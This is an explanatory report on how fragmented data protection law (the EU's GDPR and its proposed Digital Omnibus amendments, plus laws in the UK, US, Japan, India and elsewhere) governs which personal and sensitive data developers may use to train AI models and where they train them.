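# How fragmented data protection law shapes where and on what data AI models are trained

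## What does data protection law control when a model is trained?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Most of it is older than today's AI models, but it affects them because developers train models on enormous collections of text, images and records that are full of names, faces, details of illnesses and old forum posts. Countries disagree about who may use such material and for what. Whether that disagreement pushes developers to train in more permissive countries, or on different data, depends first on which parts of training the law covers.

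A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Developers usually begin with pretraining, a large stage on general material, and follow it with fine-tuning, a smaller stage on chosen examples. The best-known data protection law, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting, storing, altering, consulting and erasing them. The GDPR has no rules specific to training runs, so whether it applies to a run depends on whether any step handles personal data.

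### Whose data, and who answers for them

Suppose a company in California is building a chatbot that answers health questions and reads chest X-rays. It scrapes the web, automatically copying millions of public pages. It keeps the conversations of its users in Britain and California. It also licenses X-rays, each with the radiologist's report, from a hospital in Stockholm.

The European Union defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". An X-ray with a patient's name on it qualifies. So does one with only a patient number, if someone can trace the number to the patient. A forum post under a nickname may also qualify if a reader could work out who wrote it. The X-rays are also sensitive data, which EU law calls "special categories" and which includes health, genetic, biometric and ethnic data. The GDPR bans the use of such data unless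 one of a short list of exceptions applies. A post in which someone describes their own depression is also sensitive data, which is a problem for scrapers because they can't identify such a post before collecting it.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used, and it is responsible for that use. The hospital is the controller of its patient records, and the company becomes the controller for whatever it does with its copies. If the hospital instead hired the company to train a model to the hospital's detailed instructions, the company would be a processor, acting on the hospital's behalf. The training module *Designing and Developing AI Technologies* analyses a similar deal between a toy maker and a hospital, in which the roles depend on how much discretion the developer keeps.

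A controller also needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. Developers who scrape data mostly rely on another basis, legitimate interest, which needs no consent but requires them to weigh their aim against the rights of the people whose data they use.

Before releasing the X-rays, the hospital might replace names with codes and keep the key separately. The X-rays are then pseudonymised, but they remain personal data in the hospital's hands because it can match the codes to the names again. Anonymous data, from which nobody can reasonably identify anyone, fall outside the GDPR, but that standard is hard to meet. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. As Iceland's Data Protection Authority summarises them in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web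 scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about an individual. A chest X-ray without a name but with an age, a date and a rare condition could therefore still be personal data.

### From the first scrape to the finished weights

A controller's duties under the GDPR start before it receives any data. Article 25 requires it to address the risks of processing when it chooses the means of processing, which include the choice of training data.

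Most of the legal requirements apply when the data is collected. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, gives the fullest account of the rules for scraping. It expects developers to set precise collection criteria before they start, exclude sites that structurally contain risky data, such as social networks for minors, and respect sites that refuse scraping through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA. People also have a right to know that their data has been collected. If a developer gathers twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers, the EDPB accepts a public notice listing the sources, because writing to everybody would take disproportionate effort. If it gathers recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people with names and email addresses, it has to tell each of them.

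The chatbot company's other two sources, user questions and hospital X-rays, raise different problems. The company can easily notify its own users, but they typed their questions to get answers, so it has to justify also using them for training. The hospital took its X-rays to treat patients. It needs a legal basis to give them to the company and, because they are health data, an exception to the ban on processing them.

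When developers store and filter training data, their main duties are to keep no more than the purpose needs and to keep it accurate and secure. The EDPB suggests pattern-matching filters for fixed-format data such as phone and social security numbers, and wants developers to delete sensitive data as soon as they spot it. Filtering matters because one sensitive item can affect a whole dataset. The EU's Court of Justice has held that when a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole block, unless an exception applies. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB tells national authorities to bear that ruling in mind for AI models. A strict reading of the ruling would make almost any large web scrape unlawful. The 2026 draft offers a way around this for sensitive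 data that a scraper collects by accident, but only case by case and with safeguards at every later stage.

Arguments about location are mostly about pretraining, since it takes the most computing. Legally, it is the least distinctive stage, because reading the data counts as processing and the same controller needs a legal basis for it. It stands out because it is so hard to undo. G'sell (2025), in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, points out that complying with one person's erasure request would in practice mean discarding the model and training a new one without that person's data. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" particular data exist, but it is uncertain whether they would satisfy the GDPR. The controller therefore has to meet its duties to filter the data and limit memorisation (by removing duplicates, for example) before training starts.

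Fine-tuning datasets are small and the people in them are often known, so the excuses available for a web scrape are weaker. A hospital, for example, knows who its patients are and would struggle to claim that nobody could reasonably contact them. Fine-tuning can also put personal data into a model on purpose. The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice can never count as anonymous.

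Data protection law may also control the release of a model's weights, but regulators disagree about whether the weights contain personal data. In July 2024 the authority for the German state of Hamburg argued that a trained general-purpose model holds no personal data because, as G'sell reports its reasoning, the numbers inside don't correspond to information about identifiable people. Five months later the EDPB took a different view, saying that training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it, by deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. If the weights hold personal data, copying them to another country is presumably a transfer of personal data, and a company that licenses the model has to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. If the developer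 can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. In the EDPB's view, even unlawful training then doesn't make later use unlawful, though the training itself remains a breach.

### What brings a run under a country's law

Four facts can do it: where the developer has a base, whom its service targets, where the data sit, and who receives them.

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR covers any processing in the context of the activities of an organisation's base in the EU, wherever the computers are. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) give the example of a drug company in Stockholm whose clinical-trial data processing is covered even though it all takes place at the company's branch in Singapore. A small base can be enough. In another example, a Chinese online shop handles all its data in China, but its marketing office in Berlin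 brings the processing for its EU sales under the GDPR. By the same logic, an American AI developer with a sales office in Dublin would struggle to argue that its models have nothing to do with its European business, although the EDPB warns against treating even the remotest link as sufficient.

A developer with no EU base comes under Article 3(2) of the GDPR if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A website doesn't count as an offer just because people in the EU can open it, but prices in euros and delivery to Germany suggest one. The UK kept the same test in its version of the GDPR, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Art. 3 GDPR Territorial scope*.

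Monitoring is the more contested half. Clearview AI, an American firm, scraped images of UK residents to build a face-recognition database, and in May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million. The Upper Tribunal held in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that this processing fell within the territorial scope of both the EU and the UK regulations. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO*, the judges accepted that one company's processing can relate to monitoring carried out by another. Clearview now has permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

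The GDPR's monitoring provision probably does not cover ordinary pretraining. The EDPB does not treat all online collection of Europeans' data as monitoring; the purpose matters, and profiling individuals is the typical case. So a developer with no European base or customers can probably scrape European forums without coming under the GDPR. It is less clear what happens when the developer later launches in Europe. Article 3(2) refers to offering services to "such data subjects", meaning the people whose data the developer processes, and its customers may not be the people whose data it scraped.

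The location of data matters less under the GDPR than under some other countries' laws. A developer outside the GDPR's reach doesn't come under it just by renting servers in Spain. The Spanish server company, however, is covered as a processor and has to keep the data secure, report breaches to its client and follow the rules on sending data abroad. China's law, by contrast, covers the handling of personal data inside China, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required Tesla to store its cars' data in the country.

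Who receives the data matters because many laws restrict cross-border transfers, and remote access from abroad can count as a transfer. In the United States, Executive Order 14117 restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to designated countries, and it applies based on who the recipient is.

The chatbot company's training run is subject to three laws. The company offers its service in Britain and trains on what its users there type, so UK law applies to those conversations. The Stockholm hospital is in the EU, so EU law governs its release of the X-rays, and conditions will still apply to them in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers the Californian conversations if the company is large enough. Each law covers only part of the dataset, but the run produces one set of weights, and nobody can remove the British part afterwards. The company therefore has to satisfy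 all three laws or leave out the data whose law it can't satisfy.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer subject to Chinese law at home, also faced orders from foreign regulators. Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot over poor transparency about how it collected and stored data, and South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads. Both orders restricted the service without reversing any training.

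### What "fragmented" means

Data protection law differs between countries. The United States has no general federal privacy law, according to the preprint book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). It has state laws, and federal rules for particular fields such as health care and children's data online. An American developer that scrapes public pages about American adults doesn't generally need a legal basis of the kind European law requires.

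The GDPR's text is the same across the EU, but its results differ between countries. It lets member states set some rules, including further conditions on health data and the details of research exemptions. Enforcement varies more. Italy's data protection authority has temporarily restricted ChatGPT, ordered the suspension of the companion chatbot Replika, and blocked DeepSeek, and each measure applied only in Italy. When the Irish authority requested the 2024 opinion on AI models, it said that the national authorities had no harmonised position.

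The GDPR may soon be amended, though none of the proposed changes is law yet. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed a negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), this position would write legitimate interest into the law as a possible ground for developing AI, and Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. The Council would keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

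### What a developer can do about it

A developer facing a law it finds too strict has four options, and it can mix them.

A developer can move the training run to a country with more permissive law, which is the response people worry about. On its own, this does little to avoid the GDPR, as the Stockholm drug company shows, because the developer would also have to give up its European base and customers. It can help where the law applies based on where the data is processed. A developer can also move the run closer to the data, for example by training on the hospital's own computers so that the X-rays never leave.

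It can instead move the data to where it already has chips and train there. The company in California does this when it licenses the Swedish X-rays, and it then has to meet the transfer rules.

The company can leave out the X-rays and the British conversations. It then has only one law to comply with and simpler legal documentation, but its model is trained on no Swedish chest X-rays and fewer British expressions.

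A developer can also carry on and accept the legal risk, by publishing a notice, writing down why its interests prevail and waiting to see whether a regulator objects. In Clearview's case, the courts were still deciding more than three years after the fine whether the Commissioner had the power to impose it. Such delay favours the developer, particularly if it can later show that its model is anonymous. But a regulator can cut a chatbot off from a national market long before any court rules on how its developer trained it, as Italy's did.

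## Which personal data may be used for training, and on what grounds?

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for using personal data, and the EDPB treats none of them as better than the others. In practice, developers who train on public web pages can rely only on legitimate interest. They can't rely on consent, because they have no contact with the people whose pages they copy and often can't tell who those people are. According to the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines, publishing a post isn't consent to scraping, and neither is a website's failure to block scrapers.

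A developer that relies on legitimate interests as its legal ground must pass a three-step test. It must have a legitimate aim and need the personal data to achieve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. The developer runs the test itself before training and documents the result. A data protection authority may or may not check the reasoning later.

### The legitimate-interest test

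The EDPB (2024) set out how authorities should apply this test to AI models. An aim counts if it is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot and detecting fraud both qualify, and hardly any developer will fail this part of the test. Developers of general-purpose models may not yet know how people will use them, so the 2026 draft recommends that they describe their broader objective, for example whether it is commercial or scientific.

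Necessity looks harder to show. If a less intrusive method would work as well, such as training without personal data, the developer has to use it. It also has to justify how much data it uses. But a developer can reply that a model learns everyday language from everyday writing, which is full of names. The EDPB's partial answer is to replace real names and email addresses with fake ones, which it thinks may suit language models well because the details rarely matter. This works for a private person's forum post, but less well for a news story about a prime minister, whose name a chatbot has to be able to give.

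In the balancing step, the developer weighs its aim against how the training could affect people. The EDPB counts among the possible harms people's loss of control over their data and a sense of being watched, which may lead them to post less freely. Location and financial data weigh heavily even though they aren't legally classed as sensitive. Any benefit to the people concerned can count in the developer's favour.

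Much then depends on whether people could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB looks at where they published the data, what privacy settings they had, whether they have any relationship with the developer and whether they know that the data are online. A sentence in a privacy policy isn't enough to establish this. The EU's Court of Justice doubted in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 case about Facebook, that "product improvement" could outweigh the rights of users who had no reason to expect such large-scale use of their data, particularly children. The law professor Hacker (2026) concludes in *AI in EU Law* that reasonable expectations will rarely support AI training, since most people don't anticipate it.

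A developer that would fail the balancing step can still pass by adding safeguards, but only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. It might wait some months between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object. It might also offer an unconditional opt-out, which people can use without giving reasons and which the developer cannot refuse. Under the ordinary right to object in Article 21, people have to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

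### A public post, step by step

Suppose a woman in Lyon complains about a new cycle lane in a public post under her own name, and a developer wants to train a chatbot on it. The aim is legitimate. The developer can probably show that using the post is necessary if it replaces her name, because it wants only the text, not her identity.

The balance depends largely on where the person posted. The EDPB accepts that she can expect developers to use her post if the platform allows scraping and warns its users about it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers with a robots.txt file and a CAPTCHA and says that it doesn't allow AI training on users' data. If readers must log in to see the post, the EDPB would count leaving it out as a safeguard. The age of the post probably matters too, because people may now know that developers scrape public pages, but someone who posted in 2009 could hardly have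 expected the post to be used to train a language model.

In one EDPB example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra protection against misuse, can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, a company building a text generator generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. An ordinary web scrape doesn't meet these conditions because it also collects what people write about each other, such as a reply that names a neighbour who didn't publish that information.

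A platform training on its own users' posts can meet the test more easily than an outside scraper, because it can notify each user and offer an opt-out before training begins. A scraper can at best publish an opt-out list and hope that people find it. The test is formally the same for both, but in practice it favours companies that already hold a large collection of posts.

### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

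Legitimate interest alone doesn't permit training on sensitive data, because Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing such data and its exceptions don't include a general balancing test. Hacker considers this the main legal obstacle to training in the EU, ahead of finding a legal basis.

The listed exceptions fit web scraping badly. Explicit consent is impractical to obtain at the scale of scraping, and member states have typically limited the research exception to non-commercial work. The most useful exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It may cover a man's public post about his own depression, but it doesn't cover his sister's post about it.

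The category of sensitive data is also very wide. The Court of Justice held in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that data count as sensitive if using them can reveal sensitive information, even when they don't mention it directly. A photo taken outside a mosque or a thank-you note to a dialysis ward could qualify. Any filter is likely to miss some of this data, and under the Court's ruling on mixed datasets a few such items could bring the whole collection under the ban.

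The EDPB's proposed way out comes from a 2019 judgment about search engines, *GC and Others*. The Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to deal with a link to sensitive data when the person concerned asked it to. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can protect a developer, on four conditions:

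- its scraping is relevantly similar to what a search engine does;
- it collects sensitive data only incidentally;
- it can't reliably tell beforehand whether they are there;
- it takes measures to stop them from spreading.

Those measures include filtering before collection, deleting the data when it is discovered, testing whether attackers can extract it, and monitoring the finished chatbot's answers.

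The similarity condition is the weak point, because a search engine can remove a link but a developer can't be certain of removing a fact from a model's weights. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with acknowledging that developers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but argues that the EDPB hasn't always adjusted its requirements to reflect these limits.

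### The Cologne judgment

A German court had to decide the question before the EDPB published that draft. In April 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that on 27 May it would start training its AI on users' public posts, about a year later than first planned. It had taken a revised plan to the Irish data protection authority after the EDPB's 2024 opinion, according to court papers that Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, has put online. The association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused on 23 May.

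On the legal basis, the court found that the balance of interests favoured Meta. Users could object until the day before training began, and Meta had added measures to de-identify the data. The law firm Freshfields (2025), which calls the decision convincing, lists de-identification among Meta's safeguards.

The court had more difficulty with sensitive data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* describes how the court separated users' posts about themselves from their posts about others. The judges held that users who mention their own health or religion in a public post have made that information public, because an average user must know that anyone can read the post and that search engines can find it. This is a fairly ordinary reading of the "manifestly made public" exception.

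For posts about other people, the judges held, with some doubt, that the ban applies only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. This approach resembles the search-engine ruling, but it protects people less than the EDPB's later draft, which expects developers to filter out sensitive data before anyone complains. It also depends on people finding out about the data, and the man whose sister wrote about his depression may not know that the post exists, let alone that it is in a training set.

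The court also based an argument on the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on the safety of AI systems. The judges reasoned that lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in AI and knew that developers train generative AI on masses of scraped data, yet wrote no provision to permit such training. They concluded that lawmakers must have assumed it was already lawful.

Hacker calls the judgment "spectacularly misguided". The argument from silence does look weak, because the AI Act states that it doesn't affect the GDPR. The Act also originally contained an explicit permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias in high-risk systems, so its drafters knew how to write an exception. But the judges faced a real problem. If Article 9 applies in full, almost nobody can lawfully train a large commercial language model in the EU, and it is hard to believe that lawmakers intended this.

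The law firm Loschelder (2025) notes that the ruling is final, but it came out of urgent proceedings and doesn't bind courts in other cases. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) still sees it as an important reference point for any company that wants to train on user or customer data. When Hacker wrote in March 2026, the Court of Justice hadn't ruled on the question, so a court in Vienna or Paris could decide the same case the other way.

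### The proposed change to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle both questions by amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. A new Article 88c would confirm that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. People would have an unconditional right to object, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), a summary by the law firm William Fry. A new exception in Article 9 would allow the use of sensitive data in AI development and operation if the developer tries to avoid collecting such data and removes any it finds.

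The proposal then had to go to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and to the European Parliament. The governments first rejected Article 88c, explicitly opposing it in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Latvia had argued in March, in comments to the Council, that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In June, Denmark complained that little simplification was left, as the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) records.

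Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and restored the provision in its compromise of 3 September, according to Tar (2026) in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. Ambassadors discussed a version on 7 October without adopting it and reached agreement on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

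The new Article 88bis in the Council's version would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen reads it as keeping the balancing test, because that test is part of legitimate interest. The Council replaced the Commission's unconditional right to object with a reference to the ordinary right in Article 21. That is a weaker right for anyone whose data a developer scrapes, though Cornelißen says it would cover all AI processing, whatever the legal basis, while today it covers processing on only some legal bases.

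The sensitive-data exception became much narrower and covers only data that end up in a training set incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if it can't, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. A draft from May would also have excluded data from users' prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

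For the Californian chatbot company, the exception would help with a scraped post about depression but not with the Swedish X-rays, which it licensed on purpose. The Council would write into law roughly the position the EDPB reached by analogy with search engines, so developers would no longer have to make that comparison themselves. The Council also added an article on when pseudonymised data count as personal.

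None of this is law. Parliament's members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and negotiations with the Council can start only after Parliament votes on its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that vote in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's government voted no because it wanted a prior impact assessment and stronger protection of trade secrets, among other things, not to defend privacy. In September it had asked to cut back people's rights to get information and corrections from AI companies, according to noyb's *KI* (2026).

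The Austrian privacy group noyb is the most vocal opponent of the plan. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that the text would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including decades-old posts and data about people who were never customers of an AI company. It says the promised safeguards add nothing because the GDPR already imposes them. It also expects American and Chinese companies to benefit most, since few European ones have comparable data or capital.

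Whether noyb is right about "automatically" depends on how courts would read Article 88bis. If they adopt Cornelißen's reading, a developer would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people affected, and could still fail that test. The article would then change little, since the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest as a ground for AI. If courts read it as a presumption in the developer's favour, noyb is right. Even on Cornelißen's reading, the article could work as a presumption in practice, because few authorities will want to reject an interest that the law names.

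Supporters of reform also worry that "in the context of" is too broad. Hacker criticised the same words in the Commission's sensitive-data exception. He would limit the exception to processing that is necessary for developing models and exclude the operation of AI systems. Otherwise, he argues, a company could analyse patients' health data merely because it used AI instead of ordinary software.

Hacker nevertheless makes the best case for an exception for sensitive data. Without one, he writes, it is "de facto nearly impossible" to train AI in the EU for most commercial purposes. A clear rule would also spare courts from improvising, as the Cologne court did. He would limit the exception to socially beneficial, high-impact sectors, a restriction that neither the Commission nor the Council proposes. "Nearly impossible" describes the law better than actual practice, given that Meta has been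 training on Europeans' posts since May 2025. But developers can't be certain that a court won't later rule such training unlawful.

Businesses and several governments want simpler rules as well as certainty. Irish ministers expect the package to cut compliance costs and help European companies compete, according to White. Digital Business Ireland, a trade group, welcomed the Commission's original proposal but told RTÉ that it should have simplified the rules further. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's June draft for moving reforms from binding articles into EDPB guidance and recitals, the explanatory passages of an EU law. The restored Article 88bis partly addresses that criticism.

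### The rules in seven other countries

Elsewhere, the answer depends more on whether the data were already public. At the start of 2026, the main rules were as follows.

| Country | Public posts | A service's own user data | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Legitimate interest, with the same three-step test as in the EU | Usually legitimate interest, with notice and a right to object | Explicit consent or another listed exception |
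| United States | Generally no legal basis needed; state privacy laws mostly leave out public information | Notice, plus a right in many states to opt out of certain uses | Opt-in consent in many states; federal limits on health records and children's data |
| Brazil | Legitimate interest; no consent needed for data people clearly made public themselves | Legitimate interest, with notice and a right to object | Specific consent or a listed exception, which doesn't include legitimate interest |
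| Japan | Published purpose; no consent | Published purpose; consent for a purpose not reasonably related to it | Consent to collect, unless the person, a public body or the press published the data |
| South Korea | Legitimate interest, if it clearly outweighs the person's rights | Consent, legitimate interest or a use reasonably related to the original purpose | Separate consent, or a law that allows the use |
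| India | Outside the 2023 Act if the person made the data public | Consent, with a short list of exceptions | Same rules as other personal data |
| China | No consent within a "reasonable" scope, unless the person refuses or the effect on them is major | Usually consent | Separate consent, a specific purpose and sufficient necessity |

British law is closest to the EU's because Britain kept the GDPR's structure after leaving. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, that organisations can rely on without weighing them against people's rights, but AI training isn't on it. Brazil and South Korea also accept legitimate interest as a legal ground, and South Korea's regulator published guidance in 2024 on how developers can rely on it for public data.

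Japan and South Korea were both considering looser rules, so their rows are the most likely to have changed during 2026. In January 2026, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission published a plan to drop the consent requirement for collecting publicly available sensitive data and for passing personal data to others. The exemption would apply only when the data is used solely to produce statistics, which would include some AI development. South Korean lawmakers had proposed letting companies use data lawfully collected for other purposes to develop AI, if the regulator approves.

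India has passed a data protection law, but its main duties don't apply yet. When the government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, it gave companies eighteen months to prepare. Until that period ends, rules from 2011 require companies to get written consent before they collect sensitive data such as medical records.

No country in the table is permissive about everything. India's Act does not cover posts that people publish about themselves, but it requires consent for most uses of a chatbot's conversations. Britain would usually accept legitimate interest as the ground for those uses. Japan lets a developer train on ordinary public posts without a balancing test but requires consent for much of the sensitive data in them.

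The countries differ more over the sister's post about her brother's depression. A developer in California can generally treat it as public information unless the brother told her in confidence. In Japan the developer would need his consent, because neither he, a public body nor the press published it. India's Act would also require his consent, because he didn't make the information public himself. If he had written the post, both Japan and India would have let the developer collect it without asking him.

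## When do research exemptions and de-identification open up sensitive data?

Legitimate interest doesn't lift the ban on using sensitive data, and people rarely publish their own hospital records or genomes. A hospital could ask its former patients for consent, but only some would reply. Developers who want such data mostly rely on research exemptions or de-identification instead. Research exemptions relax some data protection duties when data are used for research. De-identification removes or replaces identifying details, so that the law applies more lightly or not at all.

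### What the GDPR relaxes for research

Under the GDPR, a controller normally can't reuse data for a purpose that is incompatible with the original one. But Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research as compatible with any original purpose, so a hospital can reuse X-rays it took to treat patients. Article 9(2)(j) lifts the ban on processing sensitive data where research needs them. In return, Article 89 requires researchers to use as little data as they can, and anonymous data where that is enough. Other provisions let them keep data for longer and refuse an erasure request that would seriously impair the study.

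The researcher still needs a legal basis, usually a public task for a university and legitimate interest for a company. Article 9(2)(j) also applies only where EU or national law permits the research and sets safeguards, and member states may add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data. Member states also decide whether researchers can limit people's rights to see their data, correct it or object to its use.

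National rules differ a lot. Germany's federal law allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interest substantially outweighs the patient's, and many German states have separate rules for hospitals. Sweden requires approval from a national ethics authority. Ireland requires explicit consent for health research unless a national committee agrees that the public interest significantly outweighs the need for it. A team could therefore run the same study of the same X-rays with ethics approval in Stockholm but need every patient's consent in Dublin. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) writes of "years of fragmented national approaches", and CIPL (2026), an industry-funded privacy think tank, makes the same complaint.

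### Does training a product count as research?

The GDPR's articles don't define scientific research. A recital calls for a broad reading that includes technological development and privately funded work, but recitals don't bind courts. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?*, EU law has treated research as deserving special rules for over 30 years but has done little to define it formally.

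In April 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). Companies can qualify, but they have to show that their work is genuinely scientific. Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026) lists six factors in the test, including a methodical approach and respect for ethical standards. A company that designs a study of how well AI detects lung cancer in X-rays and publishes the error rates has a decent case, but it would struggle to qualify if it added the same X-rays to the training set for its next release and published nothing.

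The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal defines scientific research much more loosely. The definition would cover work that "appl[ies] existing knowledge in novel ways", even if its aim is commercial. Almost any AI product applies existing knowledge in a new way, so the main limits would be the requirements to follow ethical standards and to aim to benefit society's knowledge and wellbeing.

The governments in the Council first deleted this definition, a move the digital rights network EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Several governments then asked for a new proposal on research. The definition in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is stricter than the Commission's. Researchers would have to work independently, follow the methods of their field, add to scientific knowledge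 and produce verifiable and transparent results. Merely applying existing knowledge would no longer count as research. The sentence about commercial interests moved to a recital, which still accepts that companies do research and sell the results, and that trade secrets can limit what they publish.

Under that wording, developing and testing a new training method on patient data could probably count as research. Training a product is harder to defend as research, because a better product isn't a contribution to knowledge unless others learn something from it. The distinction would be hard to apply in practice, since the company makes the first assessment itself and the same training run can produce both a paper and a product.

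Parliament is further from agreement. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that the two members in charge of the file proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be research, and others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude it. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers and libraries, objects that an exclusion would conflict with the Commission's campaign to bring AI researchers to Europe. His objection has merit, because an outright exclusion would also apply to a university lab that trains a model only to study how it fails.

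Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, from late November, proposes defining research by its nature and methods, regardless of its expected application. That would protect basic research, but it would also help a company whose product team works methodically.

### Can a company use the exemptions elsewhere?

Britain has already settled much of what the EU is arguing about. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not. The House of Lords voted to add a public-interest test, but the government removed it. However, the Data Protection Act 2018 still allows research on sensitive data without consent only if it is in the public interest, and doctors' duty of confidentiality also applies. A company training software to find tumours could argue public interest more easily than one that wants its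 chatbot to sound more knowledgeable about illness.

Europe's clearest permission to use sensitive data comes from the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025. National bodies will grant permits to use health records for listed purposes from 2029, and genetic data from 2031. The purposes explicitly include health research that develops products, and the training and testing of AI systems. Companies can apply on the same terms as universities. They can't use the data for advertising, for insurance decisions or to develop harmful products such as tobacco, and patients can opt out.

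A company with a permit works on the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which it may take only anonymous results. It can therefore take out a model trained there only if the weights count as anonymous, a question on which Hamburg's authority and the EDPB disagreed.

India's exemption looks the most generous on paper. The 2023 Act won't apply to research if nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person and the researcher follows government standards for matters such as security and data minimisation. The Act doesn't define research or exclude companies. Training a model doesn't involve making decisions about individual patients, so a company could plausibly claim the exemption, but it would lose that claim once its product used the same records to make such decisions. The exemption takes effect with the Act's main duties in 2027,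 and it is hard to predict how the regulator will interpret it.

Japan's research exemption covers universities and other academic institutions. Under the regulator's guidelines, product development doesn't count as academic research, and a company can take part only through joint academic research with such an institution. Companies can also get medical records under a separate law, which lets government-certified organisations collect them from hospitals, unless patients object, and supply them in anonymised or pseudonymised form.

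In the United States, the Common Rule adds duties to research instead of lifting them. It protects people who take part in research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it generally requires informed consent and review by an ethics board. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and asking everybody is impracticable. A company that pays for its own model training mostly falls outside the rule. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) explains that even in research that federal agencies conduct or fund, the rule doesn't cover de-identified data. American developers therefore seldom need a research exemption if they can get de-identified records.

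### Removing the identifiers

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law of 1996, offers two ways to de-identify a record. Under the "safe harbor" method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, device serial numbers and every date more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. The expert can keep details that safe harbor would remove, such as the dates of successive scans, which matter when training a model to learn how a disease develops.

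Data that pass either test fall outside HIPAA. The hospital can sell them, and the buyer can train any product on them without telling patients. In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health published more than 100,000 chest X-rays from about 30,000 patients for anyone to use. A developer could download these American X-rays, but would have to follow the rules above to license X-rays from Stockholm.

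The checklist is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for new ways of identifying people. In 2022 researchers in Erlangen trained a neural network that could tell with high accuracy whether two chest X-rays came from the same person. Anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could use such a network to find that patient's scans in a collection with the names removed.

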